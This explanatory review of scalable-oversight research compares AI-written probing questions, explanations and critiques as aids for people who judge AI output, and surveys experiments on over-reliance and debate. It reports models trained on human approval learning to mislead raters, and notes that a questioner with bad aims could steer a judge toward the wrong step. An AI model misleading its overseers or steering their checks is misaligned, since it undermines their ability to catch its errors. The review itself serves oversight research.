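# AI-Generated Probing Questions for Human Overseers, Compared with AI Critiques

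## What does it mean to give an overseer questions instead of a critique?

AI-generated probing questions are questions that a language model writes to help a person find out whether a piece of AI work is right. They belong to *scalable oversight*, the study of methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check alone. The person evaluating the work is the *judge*, or overseer, though in many experiments a weaker model takes that role. The *output* is the work being judged, such as an answer, an essay or a program. A second model, or the same one that produced the output, can help the judge by explaining the output, criticising it, or asking the judge questions about it. Questions are the least familiar of these kinds of help, and Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, call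 their use in decisions that people make with AI "relatively underexplored".

### Why judges miss errors

People who rate AI outputs usually have little time, and they miss many errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after showing them a model's answer and its argument. When the model was wrong, people sided with it 41% of the time in one set-up and 47% in another. After the researchers trained the models further on a reward that imitated human approval, those figures rose to 65% and 70%. The models were small by present standards, so the size of the increase may not carry over to current ones, but human readers still have the same limits. In a programming task, raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests. In a pilot, they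 wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, which a faulty program can easily pass.

People who are short of time go by appearances. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of AI answers leaned heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers about checking, 24% checked rarely or never, and 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Suspicion is a poor trigger for checking because an error that looks fine doesn't arouse it. People also have less to go on than when they check human work. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Co-audit* that someone who checks a colleague's summary has some idea of what the colleague meant and of how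 people tend to go wrong, and that neither helps much with a model.

Two common terms describe errors in a judge's thinking. *Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that this bias is a particular threat to oversight, because a judge who knows that a model is usually right starts out believing the model.

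All this gets worse as models improve. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Developers also train models on human ratings, so a rater who rewards a convincing error helps to produce more of them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry about the volume of work to review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and reviewers may run out of time well before the code exceeds their understanding. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier lab uses a scalable-oversight protocol in production, and the evidence on these methods comes almost entirely from experiments.

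### One wrong dose and three kinds of help

Suppose a model has to work out a dose of medicine. The child weighs 44 pounds, the prescription is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the syrup contains 20 milligrams per millilitre. The model writes:

1. The child weighs 44 pounds.
2. The prescription is 10 mg for each kilogram.
3. 44 × 10 = 440 mg.
4. 440 mg ÷ 20 mg per ml = 22 ml.

Step 3 multiplies a weight in pounds by a dose per kilogram. Forty-four pounds is about 20 kilograms, so the right dose is 200 mg, or 10 ml. The model's answer of 22 ml is more than double that. The rest of the arithmetic is correct and 22 ml is not an absurd amount of syrup, so a hurried reader could well approve the answer.

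An *explanation* is text that gives reasons for an output or for a verdict on it. Here is one for the output:

> The dose depends on the child's weight, so step 3 multiplies the weight by the prescribed rate. Step 4 divides by the strength of the syrup to turn milligrams into millilitres.

Both sentences describe the method correctly. The judge can compare them with the four steps, find that they match, and still miss the flaw. To catch it, the judge has to do the whole check anyway, now with a fluent case for 22 ml in mind. A better explanation might have mentioned the conversion to kilograms and so exposed the gap. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a model's explanation need not describe how the model actually reached its answer, so the explanation may not reveal a gap in the working.

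A *critique* is text that asserts a specific flaw in an output:

> Step 3 is wrong because it multiplies a weight in pounds by a rate per kilogram. The dose should be about 10 ml.

That critique gives the location of the error, the reason it is wrong and the correction. The judge only has to check that the weight is in pounds and the rate is per kilogram. Both facts are in the original problem, so the judge can do this without trusting the critic. But a mistaken critique can mislead the judge. If the model had correctly answered 10 ml and a critic objected that step 4 should multiply by the strength of the syrup, a judge who is unsure of such calculations might reject the correct answer. A *false alarm* is a sound output that the judge rejects as flawed.

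A *probing question* is a question about an output that asserts no flaw, and whose answer would help the judge decide whether there is one. The model that writes it is the *questioner*:

> What unit of weight does step 3 need?

With a question, the judge has to supply the answer (kilograms), go back to the problem, notice that 44 is a number of pounds, and draw the conclusion. The judge can fail at any of these steps, and one who thinks "kilograms" and reads on has gained nothing. But a question contains no verdict that the judge could wrongly believe. If the calculation had been in kilograms all along, the same question would have taken the judge half a minute and done little harm. Whether working out the answer also makes people think harder than being told it is a question for psychology and experiments.

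The question still steers the judge. It points the judge to step 3 and the units, which is a good part of what the critique does, and a questioner with bad aims could point to step 4 instead.

In practice, some questions contain critiques. "Isn't step 3 in the wrong unit?" is one example. Fischer and colleagues built a prototype for clinicians who treat chronic low back pain, and one of its questions is whether the patient's age of 47 is relevant. The text then adds that 50 is a red-flag threshold and that age correlates with the effect of surgery, claims the clinician can check only against outside knowledge. When the same researchers had a language model write the questions, a few mentioned variables that did not exist in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A question can contain a false premise as easily as a critique can, and the premise may be harder to notice in a question.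 Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, went further and rephrased whole explanations as questions, which differ from questions that leave the judge to reach the finding.

What the judge can check matters more than whether the point is phrased as a question. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as evidence only through a check that the human carries out. They say a question that only asks for clarification can guide later checks but is not evidence itself. Their example is an organiser who reviews a conference schedule by comparing entries with fixed records of speakers and rooms. The dose question passes this test because the child's weight and its unit are given in the problem, where the model cannot alter them.

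### Who asks and who answers

Papers use nearly the same words for quite different arrangements. In the dose example, the model asks questions and the human answers them. Recchia and colleagues tested this arrangement with people who had to evaluate a model's answers on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The same model also wrote a list of questions for one group to research. The model guesses where to look, and the human does the research.

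The roles can also be reversed, so that the human asks and the model answers. Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions by chatting with an unreliable assistant, and the pairs scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone. This can work well, but the human has to know what to ask, and the answers come from the system under suspicion. Confusingly, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses "probing questions" for what the judge asks the AI. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) similarly has a category of "probing follow-ups" for questions that students put to a chatbot to expose errors without asserting one, which is almost word for word the definition above with the roles reversed.

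A model can also ask and answer its own questions. In *self-ask*, a prompting method, the model writes and answers follow-up questions before it gives its final answer. In Chain-of-Verification, which Zhang and colleagues mention, the model writes questions to check its answer and then revises it. These methods may improve the output, but because no judge takes part, they don't help a person who reads the result tell whether it is right.

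Three set-ups for judging turn up throughout the literature, mostly with the judge as questioner or as audience.

In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer to a judge, who may question the AI before deciding. The experimenters assign the answer, which is typically the wrong one half of the time.

In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for the answer it chooses. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the AI advising the judge was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

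In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. Each AI attacks the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to search for all the errors alone.

A good score means different things in ordinary and open consultancy. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% in ordinary consultancy but up to 88% in open consultancy.

### How to measure whether the help helped

To count caught errors, experimenters first have to know where the errors are, which is awkward in a field about work that people cannot check. One solution, which Bowman and colleagues call "sandwiching", is to pick tasks where the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people judge the model's work, and experimenters check those judgments using experts or an answer key. Another solution is to use a *planted flaw*, an error that the experimenter deliberately puts into an output.

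*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people could detect errors in an AI's scores for teaching videos, which ranged from 1 to 5. The researchers secretly shifted some scores by at least two points and asked twelve people with teaching experience how far they agreed with each score. For a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one sound score, there was about a 77% chance that the raters agreed more with the sound one, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had dropped planted errors that nobody could verify from the video, so the test favoured errors that a careful viewer could find. Real errors can be harder to detect.

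The headline number in most experiments is overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that the judge gets right. It can hide a great deal. Take 100 answers, 80 sound and 20 flawed, and these invented results:

| | Sound answers accepted (of 80) | False alarms (of 80) | Flawed answers caught (of 20) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 68 | 12 | 12 | 80% |
| Judge with AI help | 78 | 2 | 6 | 84% |
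| Judge who accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The help raised accuracy by four points but halved the number of errors the judge caught. It made the judge more trusting, which helps on the 80 sound answers and hurts on the 20 flawed ones that oversight is meant to catch. If the model improves until 95 answers in 100 are sound, and the judge keeps the same habits, accuracy is about 84% without help and 94% with it. The accuracy gain grows to about ten points, even though the help still halves the number of errors caught.

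It is worth measuring an overseer's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues did this and found that judges in open consultancy were very accurate when the consultant was right and did poorly when it was wrong.

Catching more errors proves little on its own, since a judge who rejects everything catches them all. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of language models as judges of personalised replies, Kimi K2.5 recognised 66.5% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 24.6%, while Qwen3-32B recognised 32.0% with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed error does. Long lists of checks also tend to increase false alarms. By Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic, a judge who carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, and rejects a claim at the first failure, is guaranteed only about a 77% chance of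 accepting a true claim after five checks.

Measuring confidence reveals changes that counting verdicts misses. Recchia and colleagues asked for a probability three times: before people saw the AI's answer, after they read it, and after they did their own research. A judge whose confidence in a wrong answer drops from 90% to 55% still accepts it, so their score stays the same even though the help made them less sure of it.

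Questions also take up the judge's time, since by design they give the judge work to do. Raters had three minutes per item in the question-answering study by Wen and colleagues, while raters in the study by Recchia and colleagues spent about twenty minutes on research. A fair comparison has to give the unassisted judge as much time as the judge who receives questions.

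## Why might a question work better than being told?

The case for questions begins with the disappointing results of explanations. In many experiments, people who could read an AI's reasons simply agreed with it more, although researchers had hoped they would notice when the reasons were bad.

### What explanations do to agreement

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional AI system named Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, which the participants didn't know. Its answers included a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

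| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points, but also with wrong ones by nearly 5. Sources alone raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers given without explanations or sources was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Theta's errors therefore often sounded more plausible than the truth.

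Explanations also made people less inclined to ask questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was that Brazil has more than two thirds of its continent's population, but the figures given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the self-contradicting explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. So some people were reading closely, but most still accepted answers that the explanations contradicted. Asking "What share of 430 million is 213 million?" would have directed them to the error about Brazil.

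Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, use dual-process theory to explain why people don't use the reasons in front of them. The theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Checking an explanation takes slow thinking, and people avoid the effort. Instead, they form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a related account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. On this account, explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make it easier or more worthwhile to check the AI than to trust it.

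That second account fits the experiments in which explanations did no harm. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on real fact-checking claims, with two evidence documents one click away. People could use the verdict or say that it needed more research. They used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without a real explanation, and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on its type. These differences were not significant. But 83% of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of those who had one. The explanations replaced some of the reading, but the lost reading did no measurable harm in this test.

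*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with the simple story. The researchers first gave 27 students RAVEN puzzles, which require working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when the students saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy at 49% but raised their confidence, which is the usual pattern. The researchers then gave 80 other students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With only the AI's answer, students agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With an AI-written explanation as well, both figures rose, to 89.2% and 47.5%.

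Cohen and colleagues suggest that an LSAT explanation is easier to use because the question is also in words, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal explanation of a RAVEN puzzle back into shapes. The study had only 20 students per group and four wrong answers each, but the effect was large. Explanations therefore raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike when they are hard to check, but not in every case.

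Averages over many experiments don't settle whether an AI's explanations help people catch its errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering 420 papers on generative AI, found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave an explanation. But people who trust a mostly correct AI more will also score higher overall, so we can't tell from those gains whether they caught more errors.

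### Making people think first

If the problem is lack of effort, one remedy is to make people do some work before they decide. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick judgment when someone is making a decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps with 199 participants, who looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one forcing design, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click to see it.

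When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. Forcing also raised the rate at which people found the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing made up a bit less than half of the drop caused by the bad advice. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference.

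This is the main experimental support for the idea that effort protects people, but it supports questions only by analogy, because none of the designs included a question about the AI's suggestion. The three designs also did not differ significantly from one another. If a 30-second wait really helps as much as deciding first, the benefit may come from having time to think, which a judge could have without a questioner.

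People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. With forcing, people who enjoy effortful thinking went from 2% to 11% correct on the full task of finding the right ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was wrong. The rest went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* thinks that professionals in medicine and law may tolerate this effort, but that users of everyday products typically abandon systems that demand it.

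Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested exercises closer to probing questions. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button.

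The people who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered what-if questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from the people who clicked the button. This is some evidence that the choice of question matters, but little evidence that being asked any question is enough. People rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so user feedback may be a poor way to choose questions.

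The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results as printed. It gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. It also shows people doing better on the flawed tasks, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. A reversed coding in one of the analyses would explain the contradiction.

### Nothing to believe

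The other argument for questions is that they may do less harm when the helper is mistaken. The critic in the earlier example wrongly objects to step 4 of a correct dose calculation, and may talk an unsure judge into rejecting it. A helper with the same mistaken suspicion could instead ask, "Should step 4 multiply or divide by the strength of the syrup?" A judge who works it out will arrive at "divide" and move on, and one who can't at least hasn't been given a wrong answer to repeat.

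A confident tone makes a mistaken critique harder to resist. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites research in which people went along with systems that "tell" rather than "ask" because the systems sounded knowledgeable.

Questions don't fully protect a judge from a helper's mistakes. People know that a helper asks about step 4 for a reason, so an anxious judge may become convinced of a flaw that isn't there. A question can also contain a false premise, like the invented haemoglobin levels in the study by Fischer and colleagues. But the judge still has to take an extra step between reading a misguided question and rejecting a sound output, and may discover then that nothing is wrong.

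### What the judge loses

Unfortunately, the judge has to take the same extra step when the helper is right. In the original dose calculation, the critique stated the error, while the question only showed the judge where to look.

Experiments with explanations suggest that leaving out information can make them less helpful. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) gave people partial explanations, hoping they would think harder about the rest. Participants looked for shortest paths through networks in one study and corrected spelling and grammar in another. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Both tasks are fairly easy to check, which may be why full explanations worked so well.

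A well-designed explanation can also provide some of the benefits of a question. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 628 people who had to recommend exercises. Some received an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. Others received one that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make, and they learned more about the task with no loss of accuracy. Another group had to choose first and then saw their own choice contrasted with the AI's. They were not significantly more accurate and did not learn significantly more than the people shown a predicted choice, and they felt less competent and less in control.

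The judge's ability also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%. Their 2024 analysis found the same pattern across experiments. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were stronger at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

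Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowdworkers on judgments about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time, and the crowdworkers about 76% of the time.

Oversight matters most where the AI is stronger than its judge. A judge's weakness may be a bigger problem for questions than for critiques, because the judge has to supply the answer. But a question can isolate a part of the problem that the judge can handle. For example, someone who couldn't calculate a dose from scratch may well know that pounds are not kilograms. Whether questions help a weak judge depends on whether the questioner can find such parts.

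### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how these advantages and disadvantages trade off. In a batch of 100 outputs, 25 are flawed. A helper model points at the real flaw in 60% of the flawed outputs, which gives 15 true pointers. It also points at something harmless in 30% of the 75 sound outputs, which gives 22.5 false pointers on average. The judge accepts every output unless a pointer leads them to reject it.

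Suppose judges accept 80% of the helper's true critiques and 40% of its false ones. Suppose also that when the helper raises the same points as questions, judges conclude that the output is flawed for 50% of the true points and 10% of the false ones.

| | Flaws caught (of 25) | False alarms (of 75) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Critiques | 12 | 9 | 78 |
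| Questions | 7.5 | 2.25 | 80.25 |

Questions win, although they catch fewer flaws. The judge with critiques catches 4.5 more flaws but wrongly rejects 6.75 more sound outputs.

If 50 of the 100 outputs are flawed and everything else stays the same, there are 30 true pointers and 15 false ones. Critiques now lead to 24 catches and 6 false alarms, for 68 correct verdicts. Questions lead to 15 catches and 1.5 false alarms, for 63.5 correct verdicts. Critiques produce more correct verdicts than questions once more than a third of the outputs are flawed.

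The other assumptions matter as much. If 25 outputs are again flawed but the helper raises false pointers on only 10% of the sound ones, critiques score 84 and questions 81.75, because there are fewer false critiques for judges to believe. If the helper is the original one but the judges are weaker, finding the flaw in only 30% of the cases where a question points to it, questions drop to 77.25, just below the 78 for critiques.

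Correct verdicts are a fair measure only if a missed flaw and a false alarm do equal harm. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling signals from noise, deals with the unequal case. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it to model advice-taking through two rates, much as this example does: how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work and gives a formula for the best threshold. Slightly simplified, it is:

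threshold = (sound outputs ÷ flawed outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

A judge should reject an output only if the evidence against it is sufficiently more likely to appear with a flawed output than with a sound one. If 25 of 100 outputs are flawed, and wrongly rejecting an output is as bad as wrongly accepting one, the evidence must be at least 3 times as likely to appear with a flawed output. Moving from questions to critiques makes the judge reject an extra 18% of the flawed outputs and an extra 9% of the sound ones. That ratio is only 2, so the extra rejections do more harm than good. If 50 of the outputs are flawed, the threshold falls to 1 and the extra rejections do more good than harm.

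The better choice also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls below 2 and critiques are better even with 25 flawed outputs. For a child's medicine, a miss is surely far worse than that, because it means a double dose, while a false alarm means rechecking the sum.

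## Do people spot more errors when an AI asks rather than explains?

The acceptance rates in that example were made up. The closest real data come from an experiment that Danry and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 204 people whether short statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the reason given. One group had no help, another saw an AI's verdict on each statement with an explanation, and the third saw the information behind the verdict rephrased as a question.

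Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for software designers, reproduces one of the items. The item is an argument that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill ended in repeal. The AI's question is whether the failure of one British bill means that other government actions would fail too, and that wording makes it hard to answer yes.

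The argument also describes a repeal that didn't happen, and the question doesn't address this error. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which is still in force. Participants only had to judge whether the conclusion followed, so they could answer the question perfectly without discovering the error.

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the conversion by turning the explanation "The patient has the flu because of a headache" into a question about whether a headache means that the patient has the flu. For the child's medicine, the equivalent would be something like "If the rate is for each kilogram, does it follow that we can multiply it by pounds?" That question nearly gives the flaw away, whereas "What unit of weight does step 3 need?" leaves the judge to notice that the weight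 is in pounds. So the experiment applies most directly to questions that already contain most of a critique.

### An AI that was never wrong

People who received questions recognised flawed statements significantly more often than people who received explanations or no help. The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, also reports that questions made people keener to check other sources. It lists 210 participants instead of 204.

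Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for the claim that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. Half the people shown the claim as a plain statement thought it was logical. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player means every player will be aggressive, 70% spotted the overgeneralisation. These are second-hand figures for a single item, and Business Digest does not make clear whether the comparison group had an explanation or no help at all.

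Danry and colleagues report a gain on flawed statements, but accuracy on valid ones matters just as much. Suppose that half of all statements are flawed, and that questions raise the share of flawed ones that people catch from 50% to 70%. If people wrongly reject 20% of valid statements with or without questions, their overall accuracy rises from 65% to 75%. But if questions raise those wrong rejections from 20% to 40%, accuracy stays at 65%, and people have only become more suspicious. That could easily happen, because a question like "does it follow?" sounds like a hint that it doesn't.

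A bigger limitation is that the AI was always correct. People given explanations could have scored 100% by believing everything the AI told them, but they did worse on flawed statements than people given questions. They must have rejected, ignored or misunderstood some correct verdicts, so over-reliance on the AI can't explain their worse performance. This isn't very surprising on divisive subjects, because people may not like an AI telling them that an argument for their own side is bad. A question might avoid that resistance.

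Helping people accept a correct finding is useful, but an overseer needs nearly the opposite. The worry in oversight is that the judge will believe an AI that is wrong, and this experiment gave participants no chance to make that mistake. In *AI Enhanced Reasoning*, Danry (2023) also studied how people respond to deceptive AI explanations, but in a separate part of the thesis from the work on questions.

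In the experiment, the AI that wrote the questions made no mistakes, so the result is less relevant to oversight than popular accounts make it sound. In MIT Technology Review, the title of Heikkilä's *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense* suggests that questions would expose the chatbot's own mistakes. Microsoft lists the technique among those that could reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

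It is also unclear why the people given questions did better. They had questions to answer, but they also had to reach their own verdict, while the people given explanations were shown one. Either difference alone may explain the result.

### When the AI makes mistakes

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) showed 108 people pairs of meal photos and asked which meal would keep a diabetic person's blood sugar more stable. Each person judged 20 pairs, three times each: alone, after seeing the choice of an AI that was sometimes wrong, and after getting further support. One group of 18 got AI-written questions. The other five groups, also of 18, each got a different kind of support: a written explanation, labels on the photos, confidence levels, a form for rating their own confidence and the AI's, or a chart of how well they and the AI had done so far.

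The AI picked the wrong meal 22.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues' counts for all six groups together show what its choice did to people's answers:

| | Number of choices | Right before seeing the AI's choice | Right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1,674 | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| AI wrong | 486 | 41.8% | 26.3% |

In 203 of the 486 cases where the AI was wrong, people had already picked the right meal by themselves, but they switched to the wrong one in 94 of those 203. Overall accuracy still rose a little, from 64.6% to 67.5%. The AI alone scored 77.5%, so people could have scored higher just by agreeing with it more often.

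The questions did not significantly improve accuracy. If they had no effect, a change at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time (p = 0.302). Showing people confidence levels significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.004), but that could simply mean that they agreed with the AI more often.

Questions may still work, because with 18 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Chen and colleagues also instructed a model to write questions about how the components of each meal control, impact or raise blood sugar, rather than about the AI's choice. In the example of the child's medicine, a similar question would be "How does weight affect the right dose?", which a judge could answer correctly without looking at step 3.

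A few people did learn something from the questions, apparently by accident, because the false premises showed them what the AI had misread. One participant complained that the AI "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate" when there was clearly none, and another said such errors made them want to pick the other meal.

The other results are hard to use because Chen and colleagues contradict themselves. They write that trust fell significantly in the group with questions, but their table shows the fall in the group with the performance chart. They report in one passage that questions made people better at following the AI only when it was right, and in another that questions made them worse at this. They also describe accuracy with questions as about the same, improved, or possibly lower in different places. If the labels for the questions and the chart are swapped in the accuracy results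 too, the p-value for questions would be 0.092, which still isn't significant.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who answered questions about the assumptions in flawed AI plans accepted less of the flawed work than people who answered what-if questions. Neither group did clearly better than people who only clicked a button. GPT-4o wrote the assumption questions for each step of each plan, with multiple-choice answers that included the likely assumptions and one wrong option, while the what-if questions came from a template. The assumption questions therefore gave people specific information about the plan, which may be why they worked better than the what-if questions.

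The difference is also less certain than it looks. The significance test appears to treat the 285 judgments as independent, but they came from 95 people who each reviewed three flawed plans. Someone who is careless about one plan will probably be careless about the others, so these judgments carry less information than judgments from 285 different people would.

### Leaving out the verdict

If part of the benefit in Danry and colleagues' experiment came from the AI not giving a verdict, then other kinds of help without a verdict should work too. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested one of these with 450 people on a mock social media site. European Union law requires platforms to let people report illegal posts, and those who report a post have to give reasons. Participants in this experiment also had to choose which provision of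 German criminal law the post violated.

One group had no AI. Another saw an AI's choice of provision highlighted, with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In this third design, called *evaluative AI*, the AI is meant to supply the evidence and leave the decision to the person.

Each feed contained ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. For the groups with AI, the help was correct on one illegal post and wrong on the other. Sekwenz and colleagues used three kinds of error. A near miss was a plausible but incorrect provision, such as the one on incitement instead of the one on hate speech. An overbroad error was a related provision that covered too much, and the third kind was a provision unrelated to the post.

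When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right provision more often than people who saw a highlighted provision. Their wrong choices were also legally closer to the right answer. The advantage was clearest for near misses and overbroad errors, the mistakes a hurried reader is most likely to accept. People who saw a highlighted provision decided faster when it was correct. But the reasons they wrote for their reports were no better than those of people without AI, and sometimes worse.

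This experiment is better evidence about an AI that errs than anything from Danry and colleagues. Its obvious weakness is that each person saw only one case of wrong help. It supports giving judges material from both sides without a conclusion, but it doesn't support questions in particular, because a probing question is only one way to leave out the conclusion. Arguments for and against 22 ml of medicine, for example, might include "The arithmetic in step 4 is correct" and "The weight in step 3 is in pounds, but the rate is per kilogram," and the second of these is a critique.

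Showing people arguments for and against a decision doesn't always help, either. Fischer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which physicians received evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy hardly improved, but they valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions. This is worrying for oversight, because overseers who become more confident without becoming much more accurate are less likely to ask for a second opinion.

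### Feeling more thoughtful

Much of the enthusiasm for questions comes from studies in which people reported thinking harder. In *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people used an AI tool to make shortlists, for example of job applicants to interview. The AI suggested factors for ranking the items. In one version, each suggestion came with a "provocation", a text of at most two sentences about the risks, biases or limits of that factor. To take an invented example, if the AI suggested ranking applicants by years of experience, the provocation might be that this penalises people who took time off to raise children.

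Despite their name, these were short critiques in the terms used here, not questions. Drosos and colleagues worded them as plain factual warnings to avoid making the AI seem like a person. The inspiration, however, came from questions in earlier research on reading software, where students who regularly saw prompts such as "what kind of image have I created from the text?" showed a lasting improvement in comprehension.

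Drosos and colleagues found, based on participants' descriptions of their own work, that provocations could prompt critical thinking. How people experienced them depended on the urgency and importance of the task, their expertise, whether they could act on the provocation, and how responsible they felt for the result. But a shortlist of applicants has no answer key, and nobody had planted a flaw in the suggestions, so we can't tell from the study whether provocations helped anyone catch a mistake they would otherwise have missed.

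Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) did include real questions in *Iffy-Or-Not*. Their browser extension highlights fallacies in online comments, suggests web searches with short summaries of the results, and poses questions that readers can answer and discuss. Eighteen people tried it on a forum and then discussed it in interviews. They were more attentive to the comments and also more cynical about them. Some found the questions broadened their view, while others found the tool got in the way of what they wanted from the site.

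The extension's language model classified fallacies with an average accuracy of 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how well readers spotted errors. Even if readers had caught more errors, the improvement couldn't be attributed to the questions alone, because each highlight also came with a critique explaining what was wrong with the passage.

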